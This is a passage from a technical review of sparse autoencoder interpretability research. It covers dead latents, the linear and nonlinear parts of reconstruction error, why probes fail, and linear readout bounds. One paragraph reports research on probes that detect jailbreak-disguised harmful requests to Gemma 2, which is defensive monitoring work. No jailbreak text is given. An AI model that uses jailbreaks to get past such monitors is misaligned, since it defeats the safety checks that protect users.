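Resampling replaces a dead latent's weights with new ones that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU SAEs four times during training and generally found few dead latents at the end. Their auxiliary loss for TopK SAEs has a weight of about 1/32 in the training loss and increases training compute by about 10 per cent. The figures of 90 per cent dead latents without countermeasures and 7 per cent with them are not a controlled comparison, because the first comes from an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and the second from one with 16 million on GPT-4.

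Subtracting the mean before encoding deals directly with the outliers that Simon and colleagues studied. In practice, they set the decoder bias to the centre of the activations at the start. Their results include several direct comparisons, three of them on the protein model ESM3:

| Model and stage | Repair | Dead before | Dead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, start of training | Centring | 83% | Near 0 |
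| AlphaFold3, start of training | Centring | 98% | Under 5% |
| ESM3 layer 24, end of training | Auxiliary loss | About 75% | About 25% |
| ESM3 layer 24, end of training | Centring | About 75% | Near 0 |

Auxiliary loss is less effective here because it mainly keeps latents from dying during training and does little for those dead from the start. Centring failed on one model, the genomic model Evo1, where 58 per cent of latents were still dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99 per cent of the variance, so latents pointing in other directions are almost never among the $k$ largest. Whitening the activations prevented these deaths.

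To counter starvation, Chaudhry and colleagues combine their adaptive L1 weights with a small penalty on the squares of the latents' values. They compared this design with TopK SAEs trained without an auxiliary loss:

| Model | Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, new design | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
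| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On Llama, the new design halved the share of dead latents but raised the unexplained variance from 34 to 53 per cent. Having fewer dead latents therefore does not guarantee a lower error. Chaudhry and colleagues also suspect that limited data explains some of the remaining dead latents, because 400 million training tokens may be too few to activate highly specialised latents in a dictionary of 131,072.

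### The price of dead latents

Deleting a dead latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so its cost is the improvement that a working latent would have brought. The width law gives an estimate. If a share $q$ of $n$ latents is dead, the SAE has $(1-q)n$ live ones, and its predicted FVU is

$$e + c\,\big[(1-q)\,n\big]^{-\alpha} .$$

Suppose that with every latent working, the floor is 0.10, the width term is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Losing half the latents multiplies the width term by $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23, and raises the FVU from 0.200 to about 0.223. Other death rates give:

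| Share dead | Predicted FVU |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.202 |
| 35% | 0.214 |
| 50% | 0.223 |
| 65% | 0.237 |
| 90% | 0.300 |

Error rises slowly at first as the share of dead latents grows, because each doubling of width reduces error only modestly. With an exponent of 0.16, as in the GPT-4 fit at 32 active latents, losing half the latents would raise the FVU only to 0.212. In a full error budget, this increase is part of the entry for missing features.

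The law has to count only live latents, or the estimate will be too low. From the 4-million to the 34-million SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, total latents grew eightfold but live latents only about 4.3-fold. With $\alpha = 0.3$, an eightfold increase in live latents would cut the width term by 46 per cent, while a 4.3-fold increase would cut it by 35 per cent. A curve plotted against total width would flatten as more latents died, which could make the fitted floor too high.

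The calculation assumes that the live latents perform like a narrower SAE trained alone. This is plausible if the dead latents would have learned the rarest features, since a narrower SAE would omit those too. It is less plausible if latents stay live because of their initial alignment with the mean. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent. There were matches for 73 concepts in an SAE with 8,192 latents and no centring, and for 100 in a centred SAE with 2,048 latents. If about three-quarters of the larger SAE's latents were dead, as at the end of training on layer 24, its roughly 2,000 live latents did worse than a similar number trained with centring. The width law would then underestimate the loss caused by dead latents, at least if reconstruction suffered as concept recovery did.

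The estimate can also be too high if revived latents split existing features instead of learning missing ones. A researcher can test the assumption directly by training a narrower SAE with only as many latents as survived, using the same data and L0. The test compares this SAE's error with that of the surviving latents.

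## Splitting unexplained variance into linear and nonlinear parts

Regressing the error vector on the activation shows how much of the error is a linear function of the activation. This doesn't require a list of true features or a second dictionary. Engels and colleagues used the regression to split the error vector into linear and nonlinear parts, and proposed that the two parts have different causes.

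### Two meanings of dark matter

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used the phrase "dark matter" for features too rare for an SAE to find. An SAE with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also stores information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Features for memorised text could also be numerous and extremely rare. Olah thought that rare features might outnumber all others, and that SAEs might not find them unless dictionary learning became far more efficient.

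Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the unexplained variance itself, which can be very different from the number of features an SAE misses. A billion features that each occur once in ten billion tokens would together average one active feature per ten tokens, whereas an SAE typically has dozens of active latents on every token. Such rare features could make up most of the features a model represents and still add almost nothing to the FVU.

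### Regressing the error on the activation

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error vector, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the activation with a 1 appended, which gives the regression an intercept. Engels and colleagues fit two regressions:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \mathbb{E}\lVert e - B\tilde{x}\rVert^2, \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\big(\lVert e\rVert^2 - a^\top\tilde{x}\big)^2 .$$

The first predicts the whole error vector and the second predicts only its squared length. The linear error is the prediction $B^*\tilde{x}$, and the nonlinear error is the remainder, $e - B^*\tilde{x}$. (One version of the paper prints these two definitions the wrong way round, although its experiments use the right ones.)

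The experiments used about 247,000 activations, with SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so there are about 69 activations for every coefficient in a row of $B^*$. With that much data, a regression on pure noise would have an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 1.5 per cent, so overfitting can't account for the results.

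The first regression explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. The second explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance of its squared length. The paper's abstract gives about half for the vector and more than 90 per cent for the length. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with a similar L0 had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error.

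The nonlinear error has an FVU of its own, its average squared length divided by the variance of the activations. If the errors average zero and $R^2$ pools the squared errors of all dimensions, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \mathrm{FVU}\,(1 - R^2) .$$

An SAE with an FVU of 0.25 and an $R^2$ of 0.50 has a nonlinear FVU of 0.125. So does a wider SAE with an FVU of 0.20 and an $R^2$ of 0.375. The whole improvement is in the linear part, which falls from 0.125 to 0.075. A fall in $R^2$ therefore doesn't mean that the nonlinear error has grown.

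The formula fails if $R^2$ is an unweighted average over dimensions. Suppose the errors in two dimensions have variances of 9 and 1, and the regression explains 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. The pooled $R^2$ is 0.74 and the average is 0.50. With an FVU of 0.20, the true nonlinear FVU is 0.052, but using the average would give 0.10. The dominant first principal component that Delisle and Tan describe would also make both total and nonlinear FVU look small, because it increases the variance in their shared denominator.

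### Why the length of the error is predictable

A squared length is not a linear function of a vector, so it is surprising that a linear probe predicts it so well. Engels and colleagues show that a sum of on-off features would behave this way. If a feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength $s$, its squared strength is always $s$ times its strength. When the features are perpendicular, the squared length of the whole vector is the sum of the squared strengths, and the probe $\sum_i s_i v_i$ predicts it exactly. The prediction gets worse when strengths vary. If they follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the correlation is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.90. (One version of the paper gives 0.73 because of an arithmetic slip.)

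For Gaussian noise, the probe would explain nothing, because the squared length of the noise is uncorrelated with any linear function of it. Engels and colleagues ran the length test on the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20. They predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly, but did notably worse on the squared length of the nonlinear error. They take this as evidence that the nonlinear error is not mostly a sparse sum of the model's features. Random noise in the activations would also give a low score, and that noise would belong to the dense component.

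At most layers, the full activation predicts the length of the error significantly better than four simpler measures do. Engels and colleagues compared it with the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's prediction loss. In the first few layers, where models mostly process each token separately, the token's identity did better than the full activation.

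Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a regression on a small SAE's errors can predict which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct badly before anyone trains it. Adding the length of the small SAE's nonlinear error to the regression lowered the prediction's unexplained variance by up to 5 per cent. The pattern across widths also holds for the individual tokens that Engels and colleagues plot, where the linear error shrinks as the SAE gets wider and the nonlinear error hardly changes.

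### Introduced error

Engels and colleagues explain these results with their equation, which splits the error vector into a part due to missing features, a dense component, and introduced error (their term for errors on learned features). Only the part due to missing features should shrink much as the dictionary grows. If the other two parts already dominate at 16,000 latents, a wider SAE will make similar errors on the same tokens, as they observed.

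They hypothesize that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the autoencoder. A missing feature is still present in the activation, so if its direction is distinct enough from the others, a linear map can recover its strength and reproduce it along the same direction. The map can reproduce dense structure in a similar way. Introduced error comes from thresholds and the choice of latents, neither of which is linear.

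Many readers interpret the paper more simply. For example, a comment on *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a forum post about error vectors in circuit analysis, describes the linear part as features not yet learned and the nonlinear part as errors that the SAE itself introduces. This leaves out the dense component, which a wider dictionary would not remove.

The paper's emphasis changed between versions. The abstract in the journal listing presents introduced error as a new type, and its evidence that the nonlinear part is different includes forecasts of larger SAEs' errors. The final paper's abstract mentions neither. Both abstracts make the more cautious claim that the nonlinear error "might be fundamentally different" from the linear error. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests are approximate and leave the size of each component uncertain.

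### Two tests on synthetic data

Engels and colleagues checked their hypothesis on synthetic activations with known errors. They built the activations from the latents of a real SAE and simulated missing features by leaving some latents out of the reconstruction. They then added Gaussian noise to the activations to represent the dense component, and to the reconstruction to represent introduced error.

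The regression separated the two kinds of noise well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between the injected noise and the estimated parts. Leaving out more latents increased the linear error without changing the nonlinear error, so the plot resembled the one for real SAEs of different widths.

The regression succeeds in measuring introduced error in this test partly because the noise that a researcher adds to the reconstruction is independent of the activation, so no regression on the activation could predict it. Real introduced error depends on the activation, because the encoder computes its code only from the activation. The test therefore shows that the regression can measure errors unrelated to the activation, but not that an encoder's errors are unrelated to it.

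The method failed in a second test on simpler data. Engels and colleagues summed random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, about 100 at a time from a set of 100,000, and again left some out of the reconstruction. In one version they added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many vectors were missing. Instead, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear error together followed a parabola, lowest when an intermediate number of vectors was missing. The researchers suggest that random vectors lack some of the structure of real latents, and cite other work in which random vectors were poor substitutes for language-model activations.

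### Four comparisons on Gemma Scope

For their main comparison on a real model, Engels and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60. Its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. They trained a new SAE on each part, using about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on the linear error. Its latents were also harder to interpret. When Llama 3.1 70B described 1,000 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict when the latents would fire, it scored about five percentage points higher on the latents from the linear error.

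Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for parts that supposedly have different causes. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained 41 per cent of it. One reason may be that introduced error can also be sparse. If a latent fires at 5 when it should fire at 6, the error lies along that latent's direction and appears only when the latent is active, so a second SAE can learn it like any other feature. Engels and colleagues also point out that the linear error probably contains dense structure that is hard for an SAE to learn.

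Next, they tested how much each error matters to the model's predictions. They replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one of the two errors, and measured how much this reduced the increase in loss caused by using the reconstruction alone. Each error recovered roughly the share expected from its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. The model's predictions therefore get worse without the nonlinear error, whatever it consists of.

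Better inference hardly reduced the nonlinear error, but neighbouring parts of the model contain some information about the error vector. In Gemma 2, each residual-stream activation is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of the current layer's attention and feed-forward parts, all of which have their own SAEs. Regressions on those SAEs' reconstructions explained up to about 10 per cent of the error vector. This could help with circuit analysis, where researchers trace how features in one layer produce those in the next and the error vector appears as an unexplained input.

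Another regression, which predicted the nonlinear error from the full error vector, explained half of the nonlinear error's variance. Engels and colleagues do not find this especially surprising, and arithmetic alone would produce it. The full error is the sum of the linear and nonlinear errors, which are uncorrelated. When the two are about equally large and spread over the same directions, a regression on their sum explains half the variance of either one, even if both are noise.

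### Linear errors with nothing missing

An SAE's error can be linearly predictable from its input even when the dictionary isn't missing any features. For example, if an SAE returned $0.9x$ for every activation $x$, the error vector would be $0.1x$, which a linear map predicts perfectly.

Engels and colleagues considered whether shrinkage explains the linear error, because Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. Uniform shrinkage would make the linear error parallel to the activation, with a cosine of 1, but they measured a cosine of about 0.5. This excludes uniform shrinkage as the main explanation, but not shrinkage that varies by latent. For example, if four perpendicular features are each active with strength 1, and the SAE encodes three exactly and the fourth at 0.8, the error lies along the fourth direction. A linear map can predict this error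 perfectly, and its cosine with the activation is 0.5.

Training should remove most shrinkage of this simple kind, because lengthening the fourth latent's direction would lower the loss. Noise in the encoder's readings is harder to remove. In the earlier example of regression dilution, the best possible latent misses 20 per cent of the feature's strength on average. That 20 per cent goes into the error vector, and a linear map can predict it.

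Error from missing features can also look nonlinear. In the earlier example, two independent features share one dimension in opposite directions, $x = a_1 - a_2$, and a linear reading explains only half the variance of each. If both are so rare that we can ignore inputs where they occur together, an SAE with a latent for only the first feature returns $a_1$ and leaves an error of $-a_2$. The regression would assign half of this error to the nonlinear part, although all of it comes from the missing feature.

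Superposition makes such overlap unavoidable because, with many more features than dimensions, missing features have to share dimensions with learned ones. The calculations below use idealised activations, not measurements from a language model.

| Fault in the SAE | FVU | $R^2$ | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reconstruction is 0.9 times the activation | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Missing features hold a quarter of the variance, in dimensions of their own | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
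| Missing features hold a quarter of the variance, spread over the same directions as learned ones | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| One of two opposite features is missing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Noise limits a latent to 80 per cent of its feature's strength | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The second and third rows have the same cause and the same FVU. They differ only in whether the missing features share directions with the learned ones, which determines whether the error counts as linear.

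### How arithmetic can keep the nonlinear part constant

In the last three rows, $R^2$ equals the FVU. This follows from a property that a well-trained SAE should roughly have. If no linear correction to the reconstruction would reduce the error, the error vector is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. Take a single axis on which the activation has variance $v$, and suppose the SAE fails to reconstruct a share $f$ of it. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, the covariance of $e$ with $x$ is just the variance of $e$, which is $fv$. The best linear prediction of the error is then $fx$, and the error divides as

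$$fv = \underbrace{f^2 v}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)\,v}_{\text{nonlinear}} .$$

This formula does not depend on whether the error comes from missing features, noise or the encoder. If the SAE reconstructs nothing along the axis, the error is entirely linear. As the reconstruction improves, a growing share of the remaining error is nonlinear.

The formula also predicts the parabola in the test on random vectors. Random directions spread missing and learned features evenly over all dimensions, so $f$ is about the same in each. The nonlinear FVU is then about $f(1-f)$, which is zero when no variance is missing, rises to 0.25 when half is missing, and returns to zero when all of it is missing.

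The parabola is almost flat near its peak. If $f$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the error shrinks by a third, but the nonlinear part is 0.24 of the variance in both cases. The same can happen across many axes. Suppose an SAE reconstructs half of the activation's variance perfectly and loses half of the variance in the remaining directions. Its FVU is 0.25, its $R^2$ is 0.50 and its nonlinear FVU is 0.125. A wider SAE that cuts every error by a fifth has an FVU of 0.20, an $R^2$ of 0.40 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.120, so the nonlinear FVU would look constant on a plot.

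More generally, when error shrinks by the same small proportion on every axis, the nonlinear part stays constant if $R^2$ is one half, which is about what Engels and colleagues found. The constant nonlinear error might therefore result from where current SAEs are on the parabola, rather than from a fixed amount of introduced error. In that case, it would begin to fall once dictionaries became good enough.

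Two of their results count against this explanation. First, in the synthetic test built from real latents, leaving out more latents did not increase the nonlinear error. If the features missing from real dictionaries resemble those latents, they overlap too little with learned features to produce much nonlinear error. Second, the nonlinear error stays nearly constant on individual tokens, which the calculation doesn't explain because it concerns averages.

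A researcher could test the explanation directly. When the error vector is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, the covariance matrices of the errors and the activations, $\Sigma_e$ and $\Sigma_x$, determine the pooled $R^2$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_e \Sigma_x^{-1} \Sigma_e\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_e} .$$

If the measured $R^2$ matched this value at every width, the regression would add nothing to what the covariances already show about where the error lies. A clear mismatch would mean the reconstruction still had a linear fault, such as shrinkage in some latents.

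### Later dictionaries

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeated the regressions on SAEs trained only on medical text. The text contained about 50 million tokens from about 195,000 examples, mostly exam questions. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance. Linear regressions predicted less of the medical SAEs' error vectors and less of those vectors' lengths, and the medical SAEs had a higher nonlinear FVU.

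O'Neill and colleagues conclude that Gemma Scope does not learn many medical features, and that specialised SAEs learn them and leave a smaller error that is mostly nonlinear. The smaller total error and lower $R^2$ fit this account, but the higher nonlinear FVU is harder to explain. They define nonlinear FVU as a share of the activations' variance, so by their measure the nonlinear part grew even as the total error shrank. Learning missing linear features should have left it unchanged.

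The parabola could reconcile these results. If an SAE loses 80 per cent of the variance along an axis, the nonlinear part is 16 per cent. A better SAE that loses only 40 per cent has a nonlinear part of 24 per cent. Total error and $R^2$ both fall while nonlinear FVU rises, as in the medical SAEs, and this can happen without a fault in either encoder. Alternatively, the medical SAEs' encoders may have been worse, since they trained on only 49 million tokens, far fewer than Gemma Scope's. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations. O'Neill and colleagues also averaged $R^2$ over dimensions, so their figures for $R^2$ and nonlinear FVU need not be exactly consistent with each other.

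The rescaling factor $\gamma$, used to check for shrinkage, was close to 1 for both sets of SAEs, so Gemma Scope's 10 per cent norm deficit probably does not indicate shrinkage. A $\gamma$ of 1 also means that the error vector is uncorrelated with the reconstruction when summed over all dimensions, which is a weaker form of the condition behind the parabola.

Other work since 2025 is relevant to the dense component of the linear error, which the simpler reading leaves out. SAEs commonly have dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that these latents reflect a property of the residual stream and are not just artefacts of training. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, built a version of the low-rank dense channel that Engels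 and colleagues had proposed. Their channel is a linear map with a 24-dimensional bottleneck that runs alongside the SAE, so the sparse dictionary has to reconstruct only what the channel does not capture.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 per cent. It also improved classification from a few latents at the same sparsity. It mostly absorbed the top principal components and a few dimensions with unusually large values. The model depends heavily on this structure. Removing what the channel had absorbed multiplied the prediction loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same space, multiplied it by 2.8.

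Anything a linear channel reconstructs is linearly predictable by construction, so this dense component is an example of linear structure that is not a set of missing sparse features. But the example does not show how much of an ordinary SAE's error consists of such structure. Deng and colleagues found that ordinary dictionaries already encode the dense component redundantly. Ablating the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with it multiplied the loss by only 2.9. Much of the component may therefore already be in the reconstruction, where it takes up active latents that could have represented something else.

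Dense structure with little variance would be more likely to remain in the error vector. The comment on *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests that some intermediate results in a model's computation might have small norms and lie in multidimensional subspaces. An SAE would be unlikely to learn them, because each would take several latents and barely lower the squared error. The regression would classify them as linear, and a wider dictionary might still omit them in favour of features that reduce the error more. The comment proposes restoring the linear and nonlinear errors separately in a circuit to see which one the computation needs, a test that had not been run for the post.

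## Attributing the errors of probes

A probe's errors are easy to count because the dataset is labeled, but their causes are harder to find. The labels may be noisy or too few. The activation may lack the information, or hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. The test data may also differ from the training data.

### Tests for each cause

Label noise limits the score that even a perfect probe can reach. If a quarter of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a probe that is always right will appear to be 75 per cent accurate. Researchers can check for label noise by relabelling a sample and comparing the new labels with the originals. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports such a check for CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with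 the original labels on 25 per cent of them. In an earlier check with human judges, the disagreement was 13 per cent. A majority vote doesn't remove an error that all the judges share, so the language models may have been stricter than the people.

On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, a single SAE latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on raw activations did. But their accuracy over all the sentences was about the same, so the latent must have done worse where CoLA's labels were right. Its higher agreement with the vote therefore doesn't show that it resists label noise. When Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels, SAE probes had no advantage on average across 113 datasets.

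The usual test for a shortage of data is a learning curve, which plots the probe's score against the number of training examples. If the curve is still rising at the end, more data should help. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it can also result from noisy labels, the limits of a linear probe, or extra examples that closely resemble the earlier ones.

No test can prove that information is absent from an activation. A failed probe shows only that one type of probe did not find the information at one place in the model, and it may be at another token. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, SAE probes that used only the last token of a prompt beat the best alternative on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6 per cent. When the probes on raw activations could also use every token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7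 per cent, so much of their apparent advantage came from which tokens the probes used.

If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the information is present but not linearly readable. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression, the standard linear probe, with methods that included nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. Logistic regression was most often the best method on raw activations, so few of the targets they tested seem to need a nonlinear probe, although 1,024 training examples may have been too few for the more flexible methods.

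A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give each word a fixed random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A high score on the control task means that the probe's score on the real task may reflect memorising too. But the control task doesn't detect when a probe computes the property that the model was supposed to have computed. For example, if an activation represents two features separately, a neural network probe can work out whether exactly one of them is present, even if the model never did.

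To test for a shift, researchers evaluate the probe on a new distribution. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUC of SAE probes on new data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

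A probe's lower score on translated text doesn't show the cause of the errors, since translation changes many things at once. Training a second probe on the translated text helps narrow down the cause. If the second probe does well, the activations still contain the information and the first probe relied on a cue that did not carry over. If it does badly, the property may be harder to read in the translated text, or the labels may no longer match that text.

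### Lost information and awkward storage

With plentiful, balanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest validation score for each dataset. When they added SAE probes to the options, these scored highest on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents. It could fail because the SAE discarded the information or because the SAE spread it over more latents than the probe used.

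Probing the reconstruction and the error vector separately can distinguish these explanations. For any fixed direction $p$,

$$p^\top x = p^\top \hat{x} + p^\top (x - \hat{x}), \qquad p^\top \hat{x} = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top p)^\top z + p^\top b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The second equation shows that every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the full set of latents. If a probe on raw activations succeeds, there are four possible outcomes when a researcher trains new probes on the two parts:

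| Reconstruction | Error vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The SAE kept the information; if a few latents cannot supply it, many latents share it |
| Fails | Succeeds | The reconstruction lost the information |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Both parts contain it |
| Fails | Fails | Only their sum is readable |

Shrinkage can produce the third outcome. If a feature has strength 1 and its latent fires at 0.8, the remaining 0.2 is in the error vector, and a new probe could detect the feature in either part. A probe's success on the error vector therefore doesn't prove that the SAE discarded anything. Interference can produce the fourth outcome, because whatever it adds to the reconstruction appears in the error vector with the opposite sign. The latents can also contain information that the reconstruction lacks, since two latents with opposite directions and equal values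 cancel when the decoder adds them.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results for probes trained on SAE reconstructions to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. To test the probes on a new distribution, they used different datasets and jailbreaks absent from training. They tested both the original Gemma Scope SAEs and SAEs with extra training on chat data.

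| | Training data | Held-out data, same distribution | New distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss on Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss after extra training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the new distribution, the probe on raw activations misranked at most about one in 1,000 pairs of examples, while the probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions misranked about one in 20. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. But the probe on reconstructions classified data from the training distribution almost perfectly, so it may have learned a cue that did not generalize while the reconstructions still contained a better direction. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new data would test this, and training one on the error vector would show whether the missing information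 was there.

No probe on a single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did well on held-out data from the same distribution, but they did distinctly worse on the new distribution. This suggests that no single latent represented harmful intent.

Reconstruction error cannot predict which probes will still work on an SAE's reconstructions. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two SAEs can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different linear readouts. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly, while another reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25, but when regressions penalise large weights, each SAE distorts one that the other leaves unchanged.

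Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that penalized disagreement between regressions on the activations and regressions on their reconstructions. The disagreement was 10.6 to 11.4 per cent lower than in ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction error changed by at most about 0.3 per cent. In a similar comparison on a Pythia model, probes restricted to a few latents did not improve. An SAE can therefore keep information in its reconstruction without concentrating it in a few latents.

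### Probes on known features

In SynthSAEBench data, the labels are exact, every active feature contributes to the activation, and the training and test data come from the same distribution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic probes on this data for the 4,096 most common features and got an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

The comparison favours the probes in two ways. They were trained on labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose each probe's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data, whereas they counted an SAE latent as positive whenever it fired at all. Tuning a threshold for each latent would show how much of the gap between probes and latents comes from the threshold and how much from the latents' activations.

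### Linear readout and sparse inference

There is a theoretical argument that linear probes should struggle when many features are active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish features that the model stores linearly from features that a linear probe can read. They consider $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active, and require every probe to be accurate to within a fixed tolerance on every possible combination. Leaving out constants, the number of dimensions needed grows at least as fast as

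$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \quad \text{for linear probes, against} \quad k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

as a sufficient number for a nonlinear algorithm that searches for a sparse code. The $k^2$ arises because the interference from $k$ features can all have the same sign. To keep the total below the tolerance, each pair of features must interfere by less than about $1/k$, and the number of dimensions this takes grows roughly with the square of $k$.

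Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Linear readout would need about 20,000 dimensions and sparse inference about 920, while a typical model might have 4,096. The calculation sets the unknown constants to 1, so these figures illustrate the scaling and are not actual requirements. The theorem for features of varying strength doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the tolerance exceeds $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$. That is 2.2 here, which is larger than the full range of the features' strengths, from −1 to 1.

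The same formulas give about 2,000 and 210 dimensions for SynthSAEBench. The data has only 768 dimensions, yet the probes work well. This is possible because the bound covers the worst combination of features, while a test score averages over the combinations that occur.

Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active at strength 1. For an inactive feature, interference from the active ones has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.16. If the interference is roughly normal, probes with a threshold of 0.7 would detect about 97 of the 100 active features and raise about four false alarms among the rest. A threshold of 0.5 would raise almost 700 false alarms, so tuning the threshold can make a large difference. In the worst case, the active features are the 100 that interfere most with the one being read. Keeping their combined interference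 below 0.5 would take about 630,000 dimensions.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound for the typical case. If the directions are random and the active features are chosen independently of them, all $m$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

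ignoring noise. For the example above, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. That is not far below 20,000, but it includes the constants and grows only in proportion to $k$. It also guarantees a million readings at once. By the same argument, a single probe with a 1 per cent chance of failure needs only about 4,200 dimensions.

The worst-case bound can't explain why SAE latents do worse than probes on SynthSAEBench, because it applies to both. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a linear probe does not improve the scaling, and the encoder of a ReLU SAE has this form. The bound does not apply to sparse inference with the right dictionary.

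Linear probes are most likely to fail on unusual combinations of features. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' toy problem with three features, linear probes for two of them fitted the training pairs well but failed on the withheld pair. Whether a property counts as linearly readable can thus depend on which combinations are in the data, and someone who tested a probe only on familiar combinations would attribute its later failure to the distribution shift alone.

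In the larger experiments, with up to 500 features, linear probes were 83 per cent accurate on unseen combinations. Probes on codes from sparse inference reached 92 per cent with a learned dictionary and about 97 per cent with the true dictionary. With more features, the learned dictionaries deteriorated and the linear probes were more accurate.

The two methods performed almost equally well on language models. Across eight text-classification datasets, probes on sparse codes averaged 92.38 per cent on Pythia-70M and 95.79 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, while probes on raw activations averaged 92.21 and 95.62 per cent. None of these datasets withheld combinations of concepts, so they did not test the case in which sparse inference should help most.

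## What reconstruction errors do to the model's output

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but a model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Two SAEs with the same FVU can therefore damage the model's predictions by very different amounts.

### Errors of equal length with unequal effects

Researchers often measure the damage with KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities and is zero when they are identical. If a small error vector $e$ separates the reconstruction from the activation, the divergence between the original and the new predictions is approximately

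$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e ,$$

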